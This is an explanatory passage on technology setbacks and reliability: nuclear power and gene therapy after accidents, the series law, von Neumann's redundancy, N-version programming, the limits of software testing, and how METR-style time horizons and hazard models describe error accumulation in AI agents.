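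Some of the countries that gave up nuclear power are now changing their minds. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) reports that Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025 and that Italy's Chamber of Deputies passed an enabling law for nuclear power in June 2026. Microsoft has signed a 20-year contract for electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart in late 2027. *AI Power Demand Revives Nuclear* (BigGo Finance, 2026) counts 79 reactors under construction, the most since the Chernobyl disaster. China is building 38 of them, India 8 and Russia 7.

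It is too early to call this a full recovery. Couture and van de Wiel warn that earlier waves of enthusiasm came to nothing. More than 20 countries pledged in 2023 to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, but *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (Quiggin, 2026) found that by June the pledge had led to only one final investment decision, for two reactors at Sizewell in England. *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) reports progress with an American permit for a new type of reactor, but also that costs are still high. *New data insights* (Bernardi) expects delays to keep worldwide growth gradual. Nuclear power supplies 9% of the world's electricity, about half its share in the mid-1990s.

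The accidents therefore helped to end one technology in some countries and slow it in others. They had little visible effect on the overall trend, because countries that wanted electricity could burn coal or gas and later build wind turbines and solar panels. The change did harm, including more air pollution and carbon dioxide, but countries could still generate power.

### Gene therapy after 1999

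Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him such a virus in a trial. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped the university's gene therapy trials a few months later, and investors lost interest in the field.

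Another setback followed before the field had recovered. Doctors in Paris had used gene therapy to give working immune systems to children born without them, but in 2002 they reported that two of the children had developed leukaemia. The inserted gene had switched on a neighbouring gene that promotes cancer. American regulators suspended about 30 trials that used similar methods.

Scientists went on to develop viruses less likely to provoke a dangerous immune reaction or activate the wrong gene. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, while the field was still in trouble in the West. European regulators approved their first in 2012, and the United States approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. James Wilson, who had led the trial in which Gelsinger died, ran the laboratory that discovered the virus used in a later treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease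 that often kills infants.

Gene therapy has recovered more strongly than nuclear power so far, probably because its users had fewer alternatives. A utility that cannot build a reactor can build a gas plant, but many patients with a rare genetic disease had no other treatment. The trials were also much cheaper than reactors, so a few laboratories could continue the research without broad public support.

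### Why abandoned technologies may return

Bostrom's general reason for expecting such returns is the technological completion conjecture, which he named in an earlier essay, *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Someone will have a reason to pursue any valuable capability, and a country or company that declines leaves the opportunity to others.

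The survival formula shows why a ban would be hard to maintain. Suppose every country has given up a technology, and each year there is a 2% chance that at least one takes it up again. The ban would then have only a 13% chance of lasting a century. It would last longer if the technology needed rare materials or enormous factories that inspectors could easily find.

The conjecture is weaker than it may appear. It concerns capabilities, not particular machines, so cheap solar power and batteries could satisfy it even if nobody built another reactor. It sets no deadline, so it is almost impossible to refute, and it allows for a delay of two centuries, which would matter a great deal to the people living through it. The conjecture also applies to harmful capabilities. If abandoned technologies tend to return, black balls will too, and a society that gives one up may only have postponed the problem.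 Bostrom thinks the delay can still be worthwhile, because it allows time to develop protection first.

A political reaction could halt the whole trend only if it extended far beyond the technology that caused the accident. Bostrom writes that stopping technological development completely would require people everywhere to nearly stop inventing, which he considers hardly realistic. It would also be so harmful that he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself.

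AI is the hardest case to judge by these examples because it contributes to research in so many other fields. Cotra notes that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, and that some researchers and company leaders called for slower development. A worse accident might lead governments to ban advanced AI for decades. A ban would remove the basis for many forecasts of very rapid progress, but technology improved for centuries without AI and could continue to improve without it.

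## Whether reliable systems can be built from unreliable parts

The fear that complexity brings failure has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a machine has n parts, each part works with probability r, and the parts fail independently of one another. If the machine needs every part, the chance that it works is

rⁿ.

A machine that fails when any one part fails follows what engineers call the series law, named after electrical components wired one after another, where a single break stops the current. If each part is 99.99% reliable, such a machine works 99% of the time with 100 parts, about 90% with 1,000, about 37% with 10,000, and almost never with 100,000. For a machine of 10,000 parts to work 99% of the time, each part can fail only about once in a million times.

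Engineers can get around the series law either by making much better parts or by arranging the parts so that the machine still works when some of them fail.

### The tyranny of numbers

American military engineers ran into the series law after the Second World War. According to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s report by Air Force Systems Command, complex airborne electronics sometimes ran for only minutes between failures. Transistors were sturdier than vacuum tubes, but designers used so many more components that they lost much of the gain. The B-58 bomber of the late 1950s carried about twelve times as many active components, such as tubes and transistors, as the wartime B-17. By then, failures of components and their connections threatened even routine operations.

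Jack Morton of Bell Labs expected equipment to fail more often as it grew, a problem he called the "tyranny of numbers". Every component had terminals, every terminal needed a connection, and any connection could fail. Phipps (2008), in *Need for miniaturization and invention of the silicon integrated circuit*, recalled that Morton blamed the many places where different materials met, along with loosely controlled manufacturing.

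The armed forces tried several remedies. The Army stacked tiny standard parts into modules, and the Navy deposited thin films that acted as resistors and capacitors, then attached the transistors separately. Both approaches saved space but left many separate parts to connect. In 1958 the Air Force asked for devices at least ten times as reliable as existing components. By the end of July, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had worked out how to form every component of a circuit in one piece of silicon.

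Kilby's integrated circuit combined many components into a single part, so the series law still applied but to fewer parts. The machine with 10,000 separate components works 37% of the time. If engineers put 100 components on each chip, and each chip is as reliable as one of the old components, the machine has only 100 parts and works 99% of the time.

Buyers were hesitant at first, and critics objected that nobody knew how reliable the circuits would be. Texas Instruments began selling a circuit for evaluation in March 1960, and Phipps recalled sales of two to six a month. The first major weapon to use the circuits was the Minuteman II missile. By 1965, tests of the circuits in the guidance computer for Apollo, the American Moon programme, suggested an expected life of 20 million hours, or more than 2,000 years. At that rate, a computer with 4,000 such circuits would run for an average of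 about seven months between failures.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *July 1958*, the number of components on a chip passed 100 million by 2003 and reached 10 billion by 2015. If a chip needed all 10 billion components to work and each were only 99.99% reliable, its chance of working would have more than 400,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Chips work because their components are far more reliable than that, and because designers add spares and error correction.

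Morton's arithmetic was right for components that people made and joined one at a time. It would also have supported a confident forecast that electronics was about to stop improving, which would have been wrong within a decade. But further improvement depended on an invention, and nobody can promise a similar one for every kind of complexity.

### Von Neumann's majority voting

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, explored the other way around the series law. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), a set of lectures published in 1956, he asked whether a machine could compute reliably if every part of it sometimes made errors.

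His basic idea was to give the same information to three identical machines and accept whatever answer at least two of them produced. The voting device is unreliable too, and errs with probability ε. If each of the three answers is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the result is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three answers are wrong. The rest of the formula accounts for the voting device, which can spoil a right answer or accidentally correct a wrong one.

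Suppose voting devices err 1% of the time and the answers start out wrong 20% of the time. One round of voting cuts the error rate to 11%, and further rounds cut it to 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%, until it settles at just over 1%. But if the voting devices err 20% of the time, voting makes good answers worse. Answers that start out wrong only 1% of the time are wrong 20% of the time after one round, then 26%, then 30%. The error rate approaches 50%, where the output is no better than a coin toss. Repeated voting keeps the error rate below that level only if the voting devices err less than one time in six.

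Below such a threshold, errors need not build up over a long calculation, because each round of voting removes most of the errors from the step before. This is von Neumann's main answer to the series law. The threshold depends on the design. One in six is a limit for the most favourable case, and the first general method he proved would work needed parts that err less than 0.73% of the time. That method also tripled the number of parts with each extra step, so a calculation 160 steps long would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

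A second method needed far fewer parts, though still a great many. Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of thousands. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle carried a signal, the bundle counted as a yes, and if at most 7% did, it counted as a no. Extra components regularly combined wires from different places in the bundle to bring the share carrying a signal back towards 100% or zero. With parts that err 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 copies of everything, or at least 35 million tubes, to run for eight hours between errors. But a further 25% increase in the number of copies would have made errors 1,600 times rarer.

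Von Neumann called this impractical with the components of his day, but thought that later ones might make it feasible. Modern computers seldom need anything so drastic, because their transistors err far less often than once in 200 operations. Computer memory, for example, often stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct any single wrong bit.

Von Neumann also admitted that his treatment of errors was unrealistic. He gave every part the same fixed chance of failing, whatever had happened before, whereas real parts differ and change with age and surroundings.

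### Triple redundancy and shared causes

Engineers often use the simplest version of von Neumann's idea, in which three copies of a component vote once. If each copy works with probability r, all three work with probability r³, and exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r). Adding these gives the chance that a majority works:

3r² − 2r³.

At r = 0.99 this comes to 0.9997. The chance of failure falls from 1% to about 0.03%, so the three parts together are less than one-thirtieth as likely to fail as one part alone.

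The formula leaves out the voting device. If that device fails once in 1,000 uses, the system's failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%, so engineers have to keep it simple or triplicate it as well. Redundancy also makes a system less reliable if each part works less than half the time. When parts work 40% of the time (r = 0.4), three copies produce a working majority only 35% of the time.

The benefit of redundancy also depends on how long the system must run. If parts fail at random at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, three copies that vote by majority are much less likely to fail on a short mission than a single copy. But their average life is only five-sixths as long, because the system stops when the second copy fails. Redundancy therefore works best when people can notice a failed copy and replace it before another fails.

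The biggest weakness is the assumption that the copies fail independently. Suppose again that each copy fails 1% of the time, but that a tenth of those failures have a shared cause that disables all the copies at once. The shared cause adds 0.1% to the system's failure rate and independent failures add about 0.02%, so the total is about 0.12%, four times the rate if all failures were independent. Using five copies would reduce it only to about 0.10%. Adding more could not bring it below 0.1%, because the shared cause would disable them too.

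When a single cause disables several redundant parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure. At Three Mile Island, valves left closed after one routine test blocked all the backup pumps. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers can reduce such risks by giving each copy its own power supply, housing and shielding, but only for shared causes they have anticipated.

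### Twenty-seven programs for the same problem

Copies of a program contain the same faults, so running one program on three computers offers no protection against its bugs. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that the majority of them produce. The method gives the full benefit of redundancy only if the programs fail independently.

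John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine tested that assumption. They asked 27 students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar echoes, check them against fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

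They then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already passed several million tests. They estimated that the million tests were equivalent to about twenty years of use. Six programs never failed, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

The programs often failed together, however. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so habits shared by students at the same university can't fully explain the pattern. One program from Virginia and one from California would have failed together about twice by chance, but they did so 325 times.

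Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways they could. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

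The experiment's figures suggest that N-version programming can improve reliability, though people often take the experiment as proof that the method fails. An average program failed about 700 times in a million. If three of the 27 programs had been picked at random to vote, at least two would have failed together about 37 times in a million on average, a nineteen-fold improvement. With independent failures, the figure would have been about one in a million, so the usual formula, which assumes independence, would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

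Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing from their result. They had tested one application, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming might still work, perhaps with more versions, but advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate accounts of their work and stressed that they had examined only whether versions fail independently.

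Different programs can also be useful without a vote. The Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. This protects passengers without establishing which program is right, but it works only where stopping is safe, so an aircraft in flight needs another method.

N-version programming was long used mainly in safety-critical systems, because writing N versions costs roughly N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Lower costs do not make the versions independent, though. Programs written by one model could share misunderstandings, as the students' programs did, and so could AI agents that vote on an answer.

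### The limits of testing

Even if engineers build an extremely reliable system, they may be unable to show that it is that reliable. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applies this point to the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

If a flight-control program just met the standard of one failure per billion hours, a single copy would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing. To be 99% confident that the program met the standard, testers would have to run it for about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years, without a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 52 years, and the test conditions would have to match real flying throughout.

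Butler and Finelli considered whether testers could save time by measuring how quickly a program improves as they remove faults and extrapolating from that trend. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reduce the risk to one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults cause failures so rarely.

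N-version programming does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagined three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the voting system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Testers could measure how often the programs fail together, but measuring such a rare event takes as long as testing the whole system.

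Some systems are exceptions because their targets are modest. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* cites the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which had to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was called upon. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that about 4,600 failure-free runs would demonstrate this. Other programs have so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a test system that ran 320 cases a second on one processor core. At that speed, testing a million inputs takes less than an hour. Testing every input to a program that reads one 32-bit number takes about five months, or less with more cores. For a program that reads two such numbers, it takes 1.8 billion years on one core.

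Airlines also accumulate more operating experience than any laboratory could. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, reaches a billion hours in about 67 years. But passengers must take the risk before this evidence exists, and it applies only if nobody changes the software during that time.

Under Butler and Finelli's argument, a program might meet the standard, or even be perfect, without anyone being able to establish this by testing. Ladkin (2005) concluded that engineers should stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Past survival leaves similar uncertainty about how reliable technology is as a whole.

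### What a proof adds

Formal verification can overcome some of these limits. Programmers write a mathematical specification of what a program must do, then prove that the code meets it, usually with another program checking every step. Unlike a test, which covers one input at a time, the proof covers every input the specification allows, however rare.

The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods. As long as the proof's assumptions held, the kernel would not crash or perform an unsafe operation on any input.

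Verified software can still fail if the proof's assumptions are false. The original proof assumed that the hardware worked, the compiler translated the code correctly, and a few hundred lines of low-level code were right. Later work removed some of these assumptions, but no proof about software can stop a chip from overheating. As Brooks warned, a proof also can't show that the specification is right. If the specification requires an aircraft to rely on a single sensor and that sensor is faulty, verified software will still act on its readings.

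In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps in three formally verified systems that each spread their work over several computers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the communication protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about other software, the specifications and the verification tools. This is a good result for the proofs, but it shows that errors can remain at their boundaries, where Perrow would also have expected trouble.

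Verification therefore suits small, critical components with a clear purpose. Engineers can use these verified components to contain failures in larger, unverified programs, so a mostly unreliable system can have a few parts that people have very good reason to trust.

### What airline and data-centre records show

Airliners have become safer as they have become more complex, so complexity does not always make a system less reliable. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and later airliners rely far more on software. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that about one in every 350,000 passengers boarding a commercial flight was killed from 1968 to 1977, compared with one in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk fell by a factor of nearly 40 in half a century, or by about half each decade.

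The record has been less even in recent years. The airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association, counted one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024, when 244 people on board died across 40.6 million flights. 2025 was deadlier. In January a regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet, and in June an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 on board. These numbers do not show that the long improvement has ended. With an average of five fatal accidents a year, chance alone would often produce three to seven, and one crash of a large aircraft can account for most of a year's deaths.

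Redundancy explains only part of the improvement in aviation safety, since better training, weather forecasts and accident investigations also helped. Aviation still shows that a complex industry can become much safer as it grows. But statistics on deaths do not measure disruption, such as the thousands of flights that airlines cancelled when the faulty security update stopped computers worldwide.

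Data centres, the buildings full of computers behind most online services, have also become more reliable. The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises them, asks operators each year whether they have had an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, report the answers:

| Survey year | Operators with an impactful outage in the past three years |
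|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% |
| 2021 | 69% |
| 2022 | 60% |
| 2023 | 55% |
| 2024 | 53% |
| 2025 | 50% |

If the risk is the same in each of the three years, these figures imply that an operator's yearly chance of such an outage fell from about 36% to 21%. The share reporting one has now fallen five times in a row, but the decline has slowed. With about 750 operators in each of the last two surveys, the drop from 53% to 50% could be chance, but the fall since 2020 is much too large to be. Donnellan and colleagues warn that answers vary with the respondent's job and with who takes part, and their analysis does not yet focus on the very large new centres for training AI.

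Outages have become more expensive. In the 2025 survey, 57% of operators said their most recent major outage cost more than $100,000, and one in five said their latest impactful outage cost more than $1 million. About one in ten of the worst outages operators reported was serious or severe, about the same share as the year before. The total number of outages is still rising because the number of data centres is growing faster than the outage rate is falling, according to Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026).

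*Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) reports that outages cost more mainly because more services and businesses now depend on a single data centre or group of centres. Inflation and higher labour costs explain part of the increase. An outage rate per data centre doesn't reflect this growing dependence, because a failure that stops one company counts the same as a failure that stops a thousand.

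Suppose 1,000 businesses each run their own computers, which are down for ten hours a year at random times. Together they lose 10,000 hours of service a year, but on average about one business is down at any moment. If they all move to one provider that is down for two hours a year, they lose 2,000 hours instead, so every business is better off. But all 1,000 now stop at the same time, including any that the others would have turned to for help.

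This works well for ordinary losses, which supports Kurzweil's view that failures are becoming more manageable. It works less well for rare, extreme losses, because the businesses have replaced many independent failures with ones that share a common cause. Donnellan and colleagues found that operators still focus their risk assessments more on their own equipment than on outside suppliers and shared risks.

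The backup systems that protect individual data centres can endanger the electricity grid they share. Many data centres switch automatically to batteries and generators when the grid's voltage dips. If a large number switch at once, demand on the grid drops suddenly, which can disturb its voltage and frequency. Robb cites sudden drops of about 1,500 megawatts, more than the output of a typical nuclear reactor, that the body overseeing grid reliability in North America has documented, some of them involving data centres. Some operators are now installing larger batteries and controls to make these changes in demand more gradual.

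## Whether accumulating errors limit what AI agents can do

An AI agent that writes a program or investigates a question may take hundreds of small steps, and any of them can go wrong. Suppose the agent errs at each step with probability e, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps correctly is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

The argument that accumulating errors limit AI agents applies the series law to an agent's steps instead of a machine's parts. Under this law, an agent that errs on 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never. If the law describes real agents, they will remain useless for long projects, and forecasts in which they do most of the world's research are wrong.

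### The argument and its assumptions

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the argument about accumulating errors well known in talks in 2023, applying it to a single answer from a language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If every token has some chance of making the answer wrong, long answers will almost never be correct. LeCun thought fixing this would require a major redesign. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents and concludes that every model whose steps are not perfectly reliable must eventually collapse as tasks get longer.

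The formula holds only if nobody corrects any errors. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%.

It also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. Suppose instead that an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks and 50% of 1,000-step tasks. Real failures also cluster on particular tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at customer-service tasks for a shop. It succeeded eight times in a row on 25% of tasks, compared with the roughly 2% expected if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every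 task.

### METR's time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR measured how AI models' success falls as tasks get longer. It used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files was a shell script. Others took about an hour, such as writing a program to convert data from one format to another, and a few took eight hours or more. To establish how long most of the tasks take, skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Then 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 attempted each task about eight times.

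For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its success rate against the time people needed for each task. They called the task length at which the curve crossed 50% the model's 50% time horizon. This length is the time a person would take, and the agents usually finish several times faster.

The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a range of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. But it was four to six times shorter, so a model that completed hour-long tasks half the time could complete only 10- to 15-minute tasks four times out of five.

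Kwa and colleagues also read records of failed runs, which give some evidence of whether agents correct their errors. In 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. o1, a later model, did this in only 2 of its 32 failures, although the tasks it failed were also harder. In 16 of the 32, it gave up too early.

The tasks were tidier than most work. A computer could score all of them, and models did worse on the messier ones, although they improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. The human times came from people new to each project. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore do only what an experienced employee does in a few minutes.

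### The latest figures

METR has struggled to keep its tests hard enough for newer models. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, but it still had relatively few that the newest models could not do. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

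Growth has also sped up. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that used much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR also says in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker where a task required judgement. When models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

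The pace of growth is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

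### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's results resembled radioactive decay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work, measured in human working time, is the same however far it has got. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one day would complete a one-day task half the time and a two-day task a quarter of the time.

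This is the compounding-error formula with time in place of steps. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

To find the 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8 and solve for t, which gives

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀.

The 50% horizon should therefore be about 3 times the 80% horizon, 7 times the 90% horizon and 70 times the 99% horizon. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, should divide the horizon by another ten. Ord calculated that if horizons kept doubling every seven months, an agent that had reached 50% reliability at a given length of task would take about one year to reach 80% and about four years to reach 99%.

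The model has one adjustable number per agent, and Ord judged that it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. He called the evidence only suggestive. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was four, close enough to the predicted three given the noise, but ratios of four to six across many models are harder to dismiss. People did not fit the model either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

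### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's idea with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts whose hazard changes with age. The chance of getting through a task of length t becomes

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where s stretches or shrinks the whole curve and k, the shape, determines how the hazard changes. When k is 1 the hazard is constant, and the formula is the same as Ord's. When k is above 1 the hazard rises, as it does in a wearing part. When k is below 1 it falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next minute.

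Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had much larger values of s but no clear change in k. They failed less often overall, but their hazard did not clearly fall any faster as a task went on.

The shape alone determines the ratio between two horizons. Solving the Weibull formula for the 50% and 80% horizons and dividing one by the other gives

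T₅₀ / T₈₀ = (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8)^(1/k) ≈ 3.1^(1/k).

| Shape k | 50% horizon as a multiple of the 80% horizon | 50% horizon as a multiple of the 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 3.1 | 69 |
| 0.8 | 4.1 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 420 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 1,160 |
| 0.37 (people) | 21 | 93,000 |

METR's ratios of four to six correspond to Weibull shape parameters of 0.82 to 0.63, and GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 corresponds to 0.67. The Weibull curve therefore accounts for the gap that Ord's original model left.

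Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a half-life after all. A falling hazard makes an agent more likely to succeed on very long tasks. At eight times its 50% horizon, an agent with a shape of 0.7 succeeds about 5% of the time, compared with 0.4% under a constant hazard. A shape of 0.37 gives 22%, which agrees with what Ord had noticed about people at 12 hours. But a falling hazard also makes agents less reliable on short tasks. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under a constant hazard and less than 2 minutes with a shape of 0.7.

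These extreme estimates are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The same arithmetic implies that people with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's for 14 models, and each curve fitted better for seven. The two curves are similar in the middle, where most of the data lie, and diverge at the ends. In the fits Ord compared, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long as METR's. He concluded that horizons at 99%, a standard that much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

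METR has not tried to measure them. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### What a curve across tasks cannot show

All of these fits compare different tasks. Each point comes from tasks of one length, such as ten minutes or eight hours, so nobody has watched an agent's hazard change during a single task. In November, Zhao (2026) argued in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a curve cannot show that the hazard falls within tasks.

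Suppose tasks come in two kinds, equally common at every length, and an agent has a constant hazard on each, with a half-life of 15 minutes on the hard kind and 8 hours on the easy kind. It completes 49% of one-hour tasks. If that rate came from a single constant hazard across all tasks, the agent would complete about 0.3% of eight-hour tasks. It actually completes 25%, because it fails almost all the hard ones but completes half of the easy ones. An analyst who fitted a single curve to these results would wrongly conclude that the agent became less likely to fail as it worked, even though its hazard on each kind of task was constant.

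Tasks do differ this much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao made this exact by proving that whenever the 50% horizon on METR's kind of curve is more than four times the 80% horizon, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. Most measured ratios are above four. A Weibull shape of 0.7 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.7.

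Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative, because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's public records and found no sign of a falling hazard. The hazard appeared to rise for nine of the ten leading models in the newer data. This is weak evidence, because the rise was not clear for any of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed.

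It also depends on the assumption that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task with the same steps. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. The small open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps, eight times each, and then the same chains extended to 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains, but in only 573 of 800 on the extended ones. A second model did even worse on the opening of longer chains. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of the drop in accuracy in Qwen3-8B and about half in the other model.

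Mittal's study, published in September, also recorded individual steps, in 10,664 runs across nine models. In the hardest test, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one at a time. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with four links and 7% of the time with sixteen. Across the study's long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, which Mittal took to mean that the hazard, or the chance of failing at each step, rises during a run.

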